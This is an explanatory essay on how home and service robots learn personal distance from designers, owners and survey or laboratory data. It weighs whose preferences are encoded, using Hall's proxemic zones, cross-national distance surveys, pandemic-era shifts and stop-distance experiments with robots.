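# Whose Social Norms a Home or Service Robot Learns: Evidence from Personal Distance

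## How robots are taught to keep their distance, and who takes part

People keep a certain distance from one another when they talk, queue or pass in a corridor, and most notice when somebody gets it wrong. The anthropologist Edward Hall named the study of this behaviour proxemics. Robots that move around homes, shops and hospitals also have to keep some distance from people. A programmer may set that distance, the robot may derive it from recordings of strangers, or an owner may teach it by correcting the robot day after day.

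A household robot that brings its owner tea might spend its first week stopping a metre and a half from her chair, so that she has to get up. She tells it to come nearer, gives its closer attempts high scores in an app, and once or twice pulls it in by the arm. By the end of the month it stops at 50 centimetres, where she can reach the cup from her chair. When a friend visits and the robot brings him a cup, it stops at 50 centimetres again, and he takes a step back.

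The owner is this robot's trainer, the person whose feedback it learns from. Before she gave any, a designer at the manufacturer had chosen the metre and a half, how far her feedback could shift it, and what would count as feedback. Raters may also have scored recorded or simulated robot behaviour for a training dataset, possibly without ever standing in front of the machine. The friend is a bystander, someone who is affected by the robot's behaviour but has had no part in teaching it.

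How close the robot comes to him depends on how it stores the owner's lessons, which neither of them can see. If it stores them under her name, which engineers call personalization, he should get the default distance for someone the robot has learned nothing about. That is still the metre and a half chosen by the designer (or the raters). If it stores them as a general change in how it approaches people, the default is now 50 centimetres, and his friend has chosen the distance for him.

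### Hall's zones

Much of the work on robot distance starts from Hall's *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). The linguist George Trager stood still while Hall talked to him from different distances, and they measured the gap whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had changed. This initially gave eight distances. After further observation, Hall decided that four were enough, and he linked them to what people can sense of each other and do to each other.

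| Zone | Distance | What Hall noted there |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 to 46 cm (18 inches) | Body heat and breath are noticeable; the other face looks distorted |
| Personal | 46 to 122 cm (4 feet) | Two people can still touch, at the outer edge only with both arms out |
| Social | 122 to 366 cm (12 feet) | Impersonal business, work with colleagues, casual gatherings |
| Public | beyond 366 cm | Speeches and public figures; the voice is loud and the phrasing formal |

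Later writers do not always copy these figures correctly. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, end the social zone and start the public one at 210 centimetres. In Hall's book, the boundary at seven feet (about 213 centimetres) separates the near and far parts of the social zone. A robot that waits two and a half metres away is therefore at social distance according to Hall but at public distance according to the 2017 paper.

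Hall based his zones on a narrow group of people, and he said so. He observed and interviewed healthy middle-class adults, mainly natives of the northeastern seaboard of the United States. Many worked in business or the professions, and he thought many could be classed as intellectuals. He called the result a first approximation, "not representative of human behavior in general" or even of Americans in general, and he named Black Americans, Spanish Americans and people from southern European cultures as having very different patterns. Two years later, in *Proxemics* (1968), he explained that his subjects had generally been members of his own culture because he could seldom be certain that he was reading anybody else's behaviour correctly.

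Robotics research has adopted Hall's figures without his caveats. The clearest recent case is *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (2026), which tests whether AI models can tell from a robot's camera picture how close a person is. It grades the answers by Hall's four zones and treats the zones as levels of danger, although Hall was recording where conversation changed character among professional people in one part of one country. His evidence doesn't show whether the figures are right for anyone else, or whether people give a machine the same room as they give a person. Hall himself worried about planners who exported American assumptions about space, and saw a high chance of "forcing whole populations into molds that do not fit".

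He also divided cultures roughly into two groups. As Sorokowska and colleagues summarise it, people in contact cultures (southern Europe, Latin America, the Arab countries) stand closer and touch more than people in noncontact cultures (North America, northern Europe, Asia). Later evidence only partly supports this division. Many of the early studies that supported it compared foreign and native students in the United States, results for Asia were mixed, and no one had examined African countries until Sorokowska and colleagues' 42-country survey. *Interpersonal distance, body orientation, and touch* (1995) used video of everyday encounters in seven European countries and partly confirmed the expected north–south difference in touch, with Italian and Greek pairs touching more than English, French and Dutch pairs. The label "contact culture" is too coarse to rely on as a setting for a robot.

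### Turning a distance into movement

The simplest way to make a robot keep its distance is to set a line it may not cross. In *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation* (2020), the robot may never enter the intimate zone, which is set at 0.4 metres. The zones can change with what the person is doing, and an earlier version adapted them to people's moods, but the designers wrote the rule for how they change.

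Other systems make closeness expensive without forbidding it. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), a survey of the field, describes both approaches, and the dataset paper by Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), *Bi3*, has a clean example of the second. Their robots, which shared a small room with people in Michigan and Toulouse, choose movements that keep this sum low:

$$J = a_g J_g + a_d J_d + a_o J_o$$

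The first term, $J_g$, is the squared distance between the robot and its goal. The second, $J_d$, adds a penalty for each person whose personal space the robot enters, and the third penalizes leaving the permitted floor area. The weights $a_g$, $a_d$ and $a_o$ set how much each term matters. Many times a second, the controller samples 2,000 possible paths over roughly the next five seconds, adds up the weighted terms for each path, and uses the totals to steer.

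Suppose, for illustration, that a direct path past the visitor has a goal cost of 4 and a personal-space cost of 3, while a detour has a goal cost of 6 and a personal-space cost of 1. If $a_g$ is 1 and we ignore the walls, setting $a_d$ to 0.5 gives the direct path a total cost of 5.5 and the detour 6.5, so the robot takes the direct path. Setting $a_d$ to 2 gives totals of 10 and 8, so the robot takes the detour. The choice switches when $a_d$ is 1. The visitor is the same in both cases, so whoever set $a_d$ decided how to weigh the visitor's comfort against the robot's time.

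The penalty also has a shape, which Stratton and colleagues take from a 2010 doctoral thesis by Rachel Kirby. She modelled personal space as a penalty that is highest at the body and falls with distance, with separate widths for the front, sides and back. Studies disagree about whether people want more room in front of them or behind them, where they cannot see what is coming. The formula uses the same shape for everybody in the room. It includes each person's position but not who they are, so an owner and a guest get identical treatment unless somebody adds a term to distinguish them.

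Designers can also use recordings of people to shape the area a robot avoids around each person. For *Learning Human–Robot Proxemics Models from Experimental Data* (2025), a group at Bielefeld and Magdeburg used motion recordings of 40 people in groups of four, in which a newcomer walked around three others in conversation and then joined them. The researchers counted where newcomers walked within one metre of each standing person, then inverted the count so that ground nobody stepped on carried a high penalty in the robot's route planning. With this penalty, a simulated robot drove around a group of three that it otherwise cut straight through. The learned norm is that of the people who walked around in the recordings, although the researchers chose the one-metre radius. They suggest that, with enough data, a robot could learn a separate model for each individual.

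### Feedback, and the reward model built from it

The people in those recordings taught the robot without addressing it. Interactive training takes more effort, because people rate the robot's behaviour, correct it or demonstrate what to do while the robot practises or works. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines the main kinds of feedback. A rating is a score for a stretch of behaviour, from 1 to 10 in the paper's experiments. In a comparison, the person chooses the better of two stretches. In a demonstration, the person shows the robot how to do the task. In a correction, the person improves on something the robot did, for instance by pushing the robot into the right place. The owner with the tea used ratings and corrections.

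All of these can train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how much people will approve of a behaviour and that the robot then tries to maximise. Ratings train it directly, since the model adjusts until its predictions match the scores. Most of the rest turn into comparisons. A correction counts as a vote for the corrected version over the original, and a demonstration as a vote for the demonstrated behaviour over random behaviour. The model then fits the votes with a standard formula, given here in its simplest form, for the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B:

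$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

$R$ is the total reward the model predicts for each. Suppose four raters watch a robot stop at one metre and at half a metre, and three of them prefer one metre. The best fit gives one metre a reward about 1.1 higher, the natural logarithm of 3. A robot that maximises $R$ then stops at one metre every time, rather than three times in four, so its behaviour no longer reflects the disagreement recorded in the fitted rewards. Metz and colleagues could not observe this effect because they generated all their feedback by computer from a known reward, with no people to disagree.

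Involuntary reactions are an unusual form of feedback because the person need not intend to teach the robot anything. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call such signals implicit and give facial expressions as an example. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used brain activity, recorded by electrodes on the scalp, as feedback. The robots trained this way kept closer to the ideal paths than robots trained on sparse rewards alone. Some researchers in human–robot interaction have also begun to use implicit signals to set distance. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a shift from measuring correct thresholds in the laboratory to robots that adjust on the spot to people's gaze, posture and gestures.

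This matters for the friend because his step back is probably the only feedback he will ever give the robot. The designer decides whether the robot learns from it. In the household example running through *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback*, the robot has to learn the personal preferences of "its new owners", and a system built to that description could easily discard a guest's reaction as noise. Even a robot that registers the step may misread it, as people do. Hall reported that Americans abroad who backed away to a comfortable distance struck their hosts as cold and aloof, and one Arab acquaintance wondered whether the American thought he smelled bad.

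### A preference is not yet a norm

The owner's 50 centimetres is a preference, because she wants the cup within reach and would want that whatever other people did with their robots. A social norm, by contrast, is an unwritten rule that members of a group follow and expect each other to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists how close to stand in conversation among its first examples, along with how loudly to talk.

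The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes how the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes the two more precisely. In her account, people follow a norm out of a conditional preference, meaning that they prefer to conform provided they believe that others conform (an empirical expectation) and that others think one ought to (a normative expectation). The encyclopedia's contrasting example is tooth brushing, which nearly everybody does in the morning. It is not a norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever they expected of others.

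By that test, the friend's step back could reflect either a preference or a norm. He may be uneasy with a machine half a metre away, or he may think that no person or machine should crowd a guest. His step would look the same in both cases, and so would his answer in a stop-distance experiment, in which a robot approaches until the participant says stop. Most research on personal space yields preferred distances of this kind, and averaging them gives only an average preference, even with a thousand participants. To show a norm, a study would also have to find out what people expect of each other, or observe them changing their behaviour when others do.

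*Invisible walls* (2026) comes close to the latter. It examined when pedestrians walk between people who are interacting. Their readiness to do so depended on how the people displayed their involvement and on whether other pedestrians had already gone through. Bicchieri's empirical expectations would predict the second pattern, though a walker might also take an earlier pedestrian simply as a sign that the way was free.

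A robot in training is less able than a researcher to find out what a rating means. The owner's score of 9 out of 10 doesn't show whether she likes the distance or thinks it is proper, and only the second would give the robot a reason to keep the same distance from her guests.

### What distance can and cannot stand for

Distance is useful for studying whose norms a robot learns because what a person asks for, where a robot stops and what a designer specifies can all be measured in centimetres. Researchers can therefore compare a trainer's figure directly with a bystander's. Distance also varies, which is necessary for it to show whose habits a robot has picked up. *PopNavShift* (2026), a test of robot navigation under changes in pedestrian behaviour, cites evidence that individuals and populations differ in how they space themselves around robots and avoid collisions.

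Personal distance is a poor guide to other manners, though. *Affective Interpersonal Touch in Close Relationships* (2021) asked more than 14,000 people in 45 countries whom they had recently hugged, kissed or stroked, and considered preferred distance as one of a dozen or so possible predictors. It found more varied touch in warmer and less conservative countries, and among younger, female and liberal people. Loudness follows another pattern. Hall judged American voices quieter than those of South Asian Indians and louder than those of the Japanese, although the usual classification puts all three in the noncontact group. These are one man's impressions, but they are reason enough not to guess how loudly a robot should speak from how near it should stand. Hall also thought that cultural conditioning shaped where people direct their eyes.

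Privacy may not be a matter of spacing at all, since a robot tutor could keep a perfect distance from both a learner and a bystander and still embarrass the learner. In *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), 40 people took a Japanese lesson from a robot tutor that criticised their pronunciation and handwriting while a bystander was present. For some learners, the robot faced forward and gave each criticism aloud, while for the others it first looked around for the bystander and adapted its delivery.

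## Surveys of how close people want others to stand

A designer choosing a default distance for people like the visiting friend could start with surveys of what people say they want. The largest is the 42-country survey by Sorokowska and colleagues, who asked 8,943 people at 53 sites the same three questions in 2013. Researchers have since reused the country figures in several studies of the COVID-19 pandemic.

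### What people marked on the page

Each participant received a sheet of paper with two figures, A and B, and a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres. Participants imagined being A and marked where B should stop for a conversation to stay comfortable, if B were a stranger, an acquaintance or a close person. The researchers chose a drawing because it needed hardly any translation. They wanted ordinary residents instead of students, and recruited them through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping malls.

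The mark shows the closest B may come, not the ideal distance. A robot that stopped at a country's average would therefore be too close for roughly half the people it met there. The survey also did not ask participants what they thought their neighbours did or expected, so it measured preferences rather than norms.

Sorokowska and colleagues list several weaknesses of their survey. Participants imagined the encounter, and people do not always act as they imagine they would. The form didn't say whether B was a man or a woman. Participants answered all three questions together, so one answer may have influenced the others, and the words "close person" may have led them to choose a shorter distance. A further limitation for robots is that B was always a human being who had come to talk, so none of the answers concerns a machine that silently brings someone a cup of tea.

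### The averages and the extremes

The article gives overall averages of 135.1 centimetres for strangers, 91.7 for acquaintances and 31.9 for close persons. These cannot be averages, because the average of all participants cannot lie below the lowest country average. *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that the lowest country average for close persons was about 40 centimetres, in Norway.

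The three figures match the intercepts of the article's regression equations. An intercept is what an equation predicts when every predictor equals zero. The predictors here seem to include a national development index, so the intercepts describe no real country. The true average for strangers is probably around a metre, since Jarrett puts England near the middle of the ranking at roughly that distance. A designer who copied 135 centimetres into a robot would give strangers about a third more room than they asked for.

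MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) reports that participants in Argentina, Peru, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Austria let strangers come closest, in that order. Distances were largest in Romania, Hungary, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Uganda. The United States had the 13th-smallest distance, between Kazakhstan and Germany. Some of the values below come from Quartz's *Researchers quantified how close is too close to get to another person*, and all are approximate.

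| Country | Participants (women) | Stranger | Close person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 201 (130) | 80 cm, the smallest | – |
| United States | 424 (271) | 89 cm | – |
| England | 100 (58) | 100 cm | – |
| Norway | 100 (28) | near the middle | 40 cm, the smallest |
| Saudi Arabia | 198 (111) | third largest | more than 80 cm |
| Hungary | 237 (161) | second largest | at least 75 cm |
| Romania | 56 (48) | 140 cm, the largest | 50 cm |

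News reports emphasised Romania's top ranking, which is based on answers from 56 people, 48 of them women. The small sample is a secondary concern. If individual answers varied by about 40 centimetres (an estimate explained below), chance would typically shift the average of 56 people by about 5 centimetres, which would still leave Romania far above England. The high proportion of women matters even less, because women across the whole survey wanted only 3.7 centimetres more distance from a stranger than men did.

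The headline about Romanians may describe little more than the people two psychologists in one city could reach. The researchers recruited participants personally in every country, and both Romanian co-authors worked at a university in Cluj-Napoca. Nobody in the Romanian sample was older than 51.

### Why one number per country fails

People in Romania prefer strangers to stand about 90 centimetres farther away than someone close to them. The preferred distance for strangers differs by about 60 centimetres between Romania and Argentina, the two extremes. Romania is unusual, but even in Norway, which ranks in the middle for strangers, the difference between strangers and close people is roughly 60 centimetres. Knowing who is approaching can therefore be at least as informative to a designer as knowing the country.

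Sorokowska and colleagues offer correlations as further evidence that a country's distance for strangers is a poor guide to its distance for close persons. A correlation of 1 would mean that the answers to one question predicted the answers to another perfectly, and 0 would mean that they gave no help. The correlation was 0.69 between distances for strangers and acquaintances, 0.70 between acquaintances and close persons, and only 0.38 between strangers and close persons. Squaring 0.38 gives 0.14, so the distance for strangers accounts for about 14% of the variation in the distance for close persons.

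National rankings for the different distances agree more closely than the 0.38 correlation suggests, though with some large exceptions such as Romania. In *Recommended distances for physical distancing during COVID-19 pandemics reveal cultural connections*, Chai, El Mossadeq and colleagues took the country averages from the survey's supplement and found correlations above 0.6 for every pair of distances. The 0.38 figure is probably lower because it describes individual participants, whose differences largely average out within a country.

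A single distance per country would not be enough even if every country kept the same rank on all three questions, because people want strangers to stand much farther away than intimates. A designer using the figures for the right country would still have to decide which of the three kinds of person a robot resembles. The answer may differ between an owner who has lived with the robot for a month and a friend who has just arrived.

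### Contact and noncontact cultures

Hall's division of cultures would let a designer sort countries into two groups and give each group a setting. The older evidence mostly supports this division. Gokmen, Turen and colleagues (2020), in *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19*, review a 1968 study in which Greeks and Italians had a narrower sense of personal space than Swedes, Scots and Americans. Another study, which compared foreign students in the United States, found that Arabs, Latin Americans and southeastern Europeans needed less space than North Americans, northern Europeans, Pakistanis and other Asians. A comparison from 2004 found the largest distances among Anglo-Saxons, followed by Asians, and the smallest among Mediterranean people and Latin Americans.

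The 2004 comparison and the student study both support Hall's classification of Asians as noncontact. But people in a crowded Chinese queue may stand close enough to touch, while Americans in the same position keep their distance, according to a paper that Gokmen and colleagues also cite.

Sorokowska and colleagues' results only partly fit Hall's scheme. Argentina and Peru were among the five countries with the shortest distances, as Hall would have predicted, but so was Austria. Saudi Arabia, which Hall classed as a contact culture, had the third-largest distance for strangers. As Quartz points out, Saudi participants also wanted more room from people they were close to than Argentinians wanted from strangers. These differences make it hard to put Argentina and Saudi Arabia in the same "contact culture" category.

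The label also assumes that people who stand close are more sociable in other ways. Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic*, tested a related idea by comparing the 2013 distances for 22 European countries with a separate survey of how often people met friends, relatives and colleagues and attended religious services. Greeks, Russians and Poles accepted short distances but met others infrequently. People in Turkey, Portugal and Croatia wanted more space but were among those who attended services most often. In Portugal, as in Norway and Britain, the preferred distance from strangers was near or above a metre, which does not support a north–south rule.

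Sorokowska and colleagues hoped to replace the label with measurable factors. They fitted an equation that uses a person's age and gender and six features of the country or site to predict the distance that person prefers. The six features were average yearly temperature, two measures of parasitic disease, population growth, the United Nations' Human Development Index, and an index of how strongly people favour their own group. Of these, only temperature had a detectable effect.

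For each extra degree of average temperature, people let strangers come 0.82 centimetres closer but kept intimates 1.27 centimetres farther away. The equation predicts that people at a site averaging 25 degrees stand about 16 centimetres closer to strangers and about 25 centimetres farther from intimates than people at a site averaging 5 degrees. The figure for strangers is uncertain, and anything from 3 to 29 centimetres would fit the data reasonably well.

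This reversal does not fit Hall's scheme well. His contact cultures were mostly in warm places, where people kept less distance from strangers, which partly explains why the scheme seemed to work. But people in a contact culture should also stand closer to intimates, and in the warm countries they stood farther from them. The researchers suggest that people in cold places may stay close to their families partly for warmth, or that people in hot places may keep some distance to avoid infection. They did not test either idea, and the measures of parasitic disease had no direct effect.

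The result for strangers is also provisional because it comes from one of 18 tests (six features against three distances), and about one in 20 such tests will pass the usual threshold by chance. The result for close persons (p < 0.001) remains significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the result for strangers (p = 0.015) does not.

Age and gender had small effects. Women wanted 3.7 centimetres more distance than men from strangers and 2.7 centimetres more from acquaintances, with no difference for close persons. Most earlier studies had found that women prefer to stand closer than men do, and the researchers could only guess at the reason. The gender gap was especially large in some countries, including Switzerland, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. Someone 30 years older wanted about 2.4 centimetres more distance from acquaintances and close persons, but age made no detectable difference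 for strangers. A robot that adjusted its distance to a visitor's apparent age and sex would move only a few centimetres and would risk giving offence.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

All these comparisons are between averages, but a robot meets individuals. For a designer who knows only what country a visitor comes from, the important quantity is the share of all the variation in people's answers that lies between countries. Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation:

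$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the country averages, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of individual answers around their own country's average. The share would be 1 if everyone in a country gave the same answer, since nationality would then predict each answer exactly, and 0 if all countries had the same average.

Sorokowska and colleagues put the standard deviations for each country in an online supplement, and their article doesn't report them or the share. It shows the averages only as points on a chart, so Gokmen and colleagues measured the chart pixel by pixel to recover the values. The article therefore allows only a rough calculation.

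The country averages for strangers run from about 80 to 140 centimetres. In a bell-shaped set of some 40 values, the largest and smallest usually lie a little over four standard deviations apart, so $\sigma_b$ is about 14 centimetres. The spread within countries leaves a trace in the article's regression table, where the effect of age on the distance for strangers has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.04. In a simple model this error depends on the spread of answers, the spread of ages and the number of participants:

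$$SE \approx \frac{\sigma_w}{s_{\text{age}}\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard deviation of age within countries, $s_{\text{age}}$, is about 11 years, based on the article's description of the samples, and $N$ is 8,943, so $\sigma_w$ is about 42 centimetres. It could be anywhere from 37 to 47 because the article rounds the error to two decimals. The share of variance between countries is therefore $14^2/(14^2 + 42^2)$, or about 10%, with a plausible range of 8% to 13%. The actual standard deviations could change this share somewhat, but they would have to be very different from these estimates to make country the main source of variation.

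If these estimates are roughly right, two people picked at random from the same country would differ by about 47 centimetres on average in the distance they want from a stranger. The averages of two countries picked at random would differ by about 16 centimetres. Even if one person were from Argentina and the other from Romania, the Argentinian would want more room in about one pair in six. The owner and her friend could easily disagree by half a metre even if they had grown up in the same street.

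Some of that scatter is probably noise. Each participant answered each question only once, so a careless mark on the scale looks the same as an unusual preference. Asking people again a week later would have separated the two and probably raised the share of the variation explained by country.

The spread also means that a robot keeping the average preferred distance would stand too close for many bystanders. If people in some country want strangers to stay one metre away on average, with a standard deviation of 42 centimetres, a stranger would have to stop about 1.54 metres away to be acceptable to nine people in ten. The tea robot began at almost exactly that distance, before its owner brought it closer. Her guests might have been better off with the original distance, which annoyed her, if they want the same distance from a robot as survey participants wanted from a person.

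Other studies also find a modest role for country. *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation* used an on-screen distance task with people from Spain, Italy and Japan. A model that included both country and whether people had shared a bed with their parents explained 10.4% of the variation in personal space.

A much larger comparison covers touch and shared objects rather than distance in centimetres. In *Interpersonal value regulates infection-risky social contact across 61 societies*, Sun, Spadaro and colleagues (2026) asked 42,756 people how comfortable they would be with, for example, sitting so close that their leg touched another person's or drinking from the same bottle. Differences between societies explained about 3% of the variation in comfort and about 7% of the variation in whether people would touch the other person in greeting. For comparison, the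 researchers cite a median of 10% from a study of 21 psychological measures in 69 societies.

The study's design lowers its 3% share. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to think of a best friend, an acquaintance, a stranger or an enemy, so the difference between friends and enemies counts as variation within every society. A survey that asks only about strangers doesn't include that difference. The two shares are therefore not directly comparable, and the 3% doesn't show that 10% is too high for distance.

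The same design does show how much the relationship matters. Participants also made choices about money that revealed how much they valued the other person's welfare. Within societies, people who valued the other person's welfare more tended to be more comfortable with close contact. The correlation averaged 0.43 and was positive in all 61 societies. That average corresponds to about 18% of the variation in comfort, several times the share associated with differences between societies.

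The higher figure for greetings may also reflect a difference between norms and preferences. Sun and colleagues point out that a greeting is a ritual from which onlookers learn about respect, status and whether a person knows the rules. Comfort with sharing a bottle is more private. If they are right, societies differ more in their norms than in their members' preferences, and a survey of preferred distance will understate how much local manners vary. For example, a visitor might be comfortable with a robot at 50 centimetres but still think it rude. The gap between 3% and 7% is weak evidence for such a broad claim, though it points in that direction.

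### What the pandemic did to these distances

The survey dates from 2013, and people's answers have changed since. Croy, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *COVID-19 and Social Distancing*, compared two cross-cultural surveys with nearly 14,000 cases in total. The first took place two years before the pandemic and the second in May and June 2021, when infections had temporarily fallen. Preferred distances were 54% greater in the second survey. They rose in every country and every type of relationship, and rose more among people who felt more vulnerable to disease. Differences in who answered the two surveys could explain part of the increase, but probably not such a large and widespread one.

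A rise of 54% adds 54 centimetres to a distance of one metre, which is nearly as large as the gap between Argentina and Romania in 2013. The date of a survey can evidently matter as much as the country when a designer chooses a default distance.

Participants also reported more touching during the pandemic than before it, which Croy and colleagues had not expected. One possible reason they nevertheless asked for more distance is that they were reporting a rule. Chai and colleagues found that by mid-June 2020, 45% of countries recommended a distance of one metre or three feet, and another 49% recommended a larger distance, up to two metres. Someone who marked two metres in 2021 may have wanted that much room, or may have had official advice in mind. Because the advice gave specific, widely known distances, a survey of preferences could have unintentionally measured a norm.

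The distancing advice may have followed older habits. Among 40 countries with both kinds of data, those where people had kept intimates farther away before the pandemic tended to recommend a larger distance. The link is barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence. Chai and colleagues suggest that health authorities may have chosen distances they thought people would keep.

Perception may have changed too. Givon-Benjio, Sokolover and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of interpersonal distance and social distancing before and during COVID-19 pandemic*, found that after the outbreak people saw others as farther away than they were. A person with that bias could ask for a metre and a half on a form but be comfortable with less in person. A robot that used the distance on the form would then stand too far away.

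It is less clear whether the increase lasted. In *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis*, Welsch, Wessels and colleagues (2021) surveyed 136 people in Germany during the first wave of infections in spring 2020, with follow-ups in August and October. Preferred distance rose and fell with the number of infections, which suggests the increase was temporary. But participants expected to keep some of the extra distance even after the risk was gone.

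The later evidence is indirect. *Social distancing between personal belongings during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites a finding that people in Japan felt no more susceptible to infection in 2023 than before the pandemic. Since preferred distance rose most among people who felt vulnerable, some of that increase has probably disappeared. But this inference relies on a feeling reported in one country, and it can't replace asking people in many countries about their preferred distance again.

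A robot that stored its distances in June 2021 might now stand too far from everybody, and one whose designer used the 2013 figures would have stood too close for most people in 2021. The owner would notice either mistake and correct her robot within days, but her friend sees the robot too rarely to do the same.

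## Laboratory experiments on how close a robot may come

The surveys asked about distance from another person, so a designer who relies on them has to assume that people want the same distance from a robot. Laboratory experiments avoid that assumption by putting a robot in the room and finding out where people want it to stop.

### The stop-distance method

Most of these experiments use some form of the stop-distance method. Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2005) describe it step by step in *The Influence of Subjects’ Personality Traits on Personal Spatial Zones*. They furnished a conference room at the University of Hertfordshire to look like a living room and taped a scale with half-metre marks along its diagonal. Two hidden operators drove a PeopleBot, a research robot 1.1 metres tall with a hooked lifting arm. The robot wandered around for five to ten minutes while each of the 28 participants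 filled in questionnaires, so that they could get used to it.

The experimenter first asked the participant to walk toward the robot as far as they felt comfortable, then to go as close as they physically could, then to move back to a comfortable distance, and then to repeat the sequence. The researchers averaged the four comfortable distances. Next, the robot twice drove straight at the participant at about a metre per second while the participant stood still and said "stop" when it was close enough.

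The robot came 25 centimetres closer for every quarter of a second a participant hesitated. The operators also needed time to react, and the robot usually overshot by half a metre or more. Walters and colleagues therefore used the video to estimate, to the nearest 25 centimetres, where the robot had been when the participant spoke. A safety system also kept the robot at least 50 centimetres from anyone, and 38% of participants let it come all the way to that limit. Some of them might have accepted 40 centimetres and others 10, but Walters and colleagues could record only 50 for all of them.

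Other researchers have changed almost every part of this procedure. Obaid, Sandoval and colleagues (2016), in *Stop! That is Close Enough. How Body Postures Influence Human-Robot Proximity*, used a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall that walked at 16 centimetres per second. It started 1.7 metres away, so nobody could ask for more room. Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007), in *Living with Robots*, gave participants a button to press. In half the trials, the button made the robot stop or turn away. In the other half, it only recorded the distance, and the robot kept coming until it was as little as 12 centimetres away. People pressed the button at about the same distance in both cases.

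Some experiments have no robot in the room. Hantula, Ouellette and colleagues (2023), in *Proxemic Zones Differ between Humans and Mobile Robots*, showed participants first-person videos of a robot or a human coming towards them. Kühne, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) tested 66 people online, according to Robophilosophy's *Interpersonal Distance Preferences in Human-Robot Interactions*. Participants judged scenes of a person and a robot face to face at various distances, and had to respond to some scenes and hold back on others. The researchers interpreted the reaction times as showing that people preferred larger distances. But reaction times can't be converted into centimetres, and people may judge someone else's encounter differently from a robot's approach to themselves.

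Virtual reality falls between a physical robot and one on a screen, since the participant at least seems to share a space with the robot. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) pooled 34 studies relevant to whether virtual reality and screens are good enough substitutes for a physical robot. They found no significant difference between robots that were physically present and those that were not in how human, present or engaging people found them. This only weakly supports measuring personal space on a screen, because the results varied between studies and none of the three outcomes is a distance.

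### What changes the distance

Obaid and colleagues had 22 New Zealanders walk up to the Nao while it sat or stood. They stopped 35 centimetres from the sitting robot and 50 centimetres from the standing one. The researchers explain this with Argyle and Dean's equilibrium model, an older theory of conversation in which people who feel that one kind of closeness has increased (more eye contact, for instance) compensate by reducing another. They suggest that a standing robot is more imposing, so people stay farther back. But a sitting Nao is also shorter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of posture from that of height.

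Rajamohan, Scully-Allison and colleagues, in *Factors Influencing The Human Preferred Interaction Distance*, tested height more directly with 40 students in Nevada. They used a Nao and a PR2, a much larger two-armed robot whose adjustable spine they set to make it 133 or 164.5 centimetres tall. The students kept taller robots farther away. The fairest comparison is between the two PR2 settings, because a Nao differs from a PR2 in nearly everything else too. The experimenters had explained Hall's four zones beforehand and asked participants to stop at the edge of each. The distances therefore show where the students thought Hall's zones lay around a robot, which may not be where they would have stopped unprompted.

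The distance people prefer also depends on the robot's task. In trials by Koay and colleagues, 33 staff and students met a PeopleBot that looked either mechanical or somewhat human. On average, they wanted it to stop at 60 centimetres when it only approached and turned away, and at 61 when they had to give it voice commands. When it carried a tray with three upturned cups that they had to look under, they let it come to 49 centimetres, almost exactly the distance the tea robot's owner wants. People also kept the human-looking versions farther away at the first meeting, while the robot's height had little effect.

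| Experiment | Participants | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and colleagues | 28 adults, England | PeopleBot, 110 cm | 11 people came within 45 cm; 6 stayed beyond 120 cm |
| Koay and colleagues | 33 adults, England | PeopleBot, four versions | 49 to 61 cm on average, depending on the task |
| Obaid and colleagues | 22 adults, New Zealand | Nao, 58 cm | 35 cm from a sitting robot, 50 cm from a standing one |
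| Rajamohan and colleagues | 40 students, United States | Nao and PR2, 58 to 164.5 cm | Larger zones around taller robots |

People's experience and attitudes may affect the distance they keep as much as anything about the robot does. Obaid and colleagues summarise a 2009 experiment by Takayama and Pantofaru, in which people with pets or previous experience of robots left less room, while people with negative attitudes to robots left more. They also cite a 2011 study by Mumm and Mutlu, in which disliking the robot was the strongest predictor of keeping away from it. In Obaid and colleagues' own experiment, participants who had met a robot before stood about 32 centimetres closer than the others. That estimate is very uncertain (the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 60 centimetres), and people who seek out robots may already have liked them.

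Takayama and Pantofaru also turned the robot's head towards the participant. According to Obaid and colleagues, women then kept more distance and men kept less. In *Making Appearances*, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) report that mutual gaze increased the distance in the same experiment, but they do not mention men. A designer who read only the second summary would turn the robot's head away from men as well as women.

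Other results for men and women are no more consistent. The eight women in Obaid and colleagues' sample stood 39 centimetres closer than the men, but with so few women the difference could be chance. In Nevada, women wanted more room than men, especially from the tallest robot, which was 7 centimetres taller than the average woman in the study and 15 centimetres shorter than the average man. In *A personalized robot companion?*, Syrdal, Koay and colleagues (2007) reanalysed data from the 33 people in the Hertfordshire trials and found no overall difference between men and women, although the men kept the robot farther away when it came straight at them than when it came from the side.

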